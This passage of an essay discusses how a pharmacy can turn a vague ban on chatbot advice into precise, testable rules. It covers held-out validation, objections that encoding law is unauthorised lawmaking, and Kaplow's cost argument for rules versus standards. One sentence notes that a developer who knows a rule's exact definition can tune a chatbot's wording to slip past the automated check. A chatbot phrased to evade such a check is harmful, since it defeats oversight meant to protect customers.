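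Once she has made those changes, V will probably score close to 50 out of 50 on the same cases, but that is almost no evidence that the revised rule works, because those cases prompted the changes. *Playing Against the Machine* developed its rules on one half of the data and used the other half once. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, the coders had to move to a new block of material after every revision. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a second round of coding on cases that had already prompted a revision, and states that this does not validate the revised version. The pharmacy also needs 50 new cases to test its revised rule.

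Even a perfect score on new cases has limits. According to the same paper, when two coders agree on 26 out of 26 cases, their true agreement rate could still be as low as 87%. For 50 out of 50, the figure is about 93%. The score also doesn't show how often V departs from the managers' wishes in ordinary traffic, because these cases were chosen partly for their difficulty.

### Is this unauthorised lawmaking?

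Critics object that whoever decomposes a rule is making a new one without permission. Escher and colleagues argue that developers who translate law into code often alter it, and that these changes escape democratic oversight. They cite a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the law.

Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, gives the objection a deeper basis by distinguishing legality, where people can argue about what a rule ought to mean in their circumstances, from legalism, where they simply comply. Somebody has to use judgement to apply a rule written in ordinary language, which leaves room for argument, while self-executing code takes effect without that step. Diver still thinks that some attempts to write rules as code could strengthen legal protection.

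Decomposition doesn't add interpretation where there was none, because somebody always has to fill in the details of a vague rule. Hart argued that a person has to take responsibility for deciding whether a word covers a case, and the court clerks Greacen described did this at the counter every day, inconsistently and without any record. A decomposition is at least written down and signed by a named person. The complaint about authority still stands, though, because a mistake in V affects every customer, while a clerk's mistake affects one caller.

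The objection is weak when a company decomposes its own ban, because its managers can approve V themselves, but it is much stronger when the rule is a statute. If a few chatbot companies decide what counts as "therapeutic communication" in Illinois, their definitions will determine what most residents receive long before a court considers them. The companies should at least publish their definitions, defer to the statute's wording wherever the two conflict, and change their software when a court disagrees with them. Witt and colleagues similarly treat an encoding of legislation as one reading of the law, never a replacement for it.

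### When to keep the vague standard

Another objection is that some rules work better when they are vague. Witt and colleagues note that legislators may deliberately choose open wording so that a law survives changes in technology and courts can apply it to new facts. Precise wording also helps people who want to evade a rule. A developer who knows the definition of R can adjust a chatbot until it writes "people in your position usually stop" and passes the check.

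In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow offered a way to choose between rules and standards. Writing a rule takes a lot of work because someone has to investigate and decide the cases in advance. A standard is easier to write but leaves that work to whoever applies it, case by case. Rules therefore make sense when situations are common and similar, and standards when they are rare and varied.

Suppose it costs the pharmacy £20,000 to define, build and test a component for questions about test results. A pharmacist's judgement costs £1 per message, and the automated check costs 1p. The component pays for itself after about 20,200 messages (£20,000 divided by 99p), which takes about nine months if customers ask 500 such questions a week. If only two customers a year write from remote islands, a component for them will never pay for itself, so a pharmacist should read their messages. This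 calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could change the answer in either direction.

Kaplow's argument doesn't support leaving the whole ban vague. A standard works because a competent person applies it. No pharmacist will read a million messages, so the model's interpretation would mostly determine what the ban covers.

Hart thought that every legal system compromises between fixed rules that people can apply for themselves and questions that officials settle later. The pharmacy can do the same by using V for common cases and keeping the original three words, with their purpose, for cases the definitions don't clearly cover. A pharmacist handles those, and if the same kind keeps coming back, the managers can add a rule for it to the next version. This depends on the software recognising unusual cases, and a learned check can give a wrong answer with high confidence in a case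 like that of the woman on the island.
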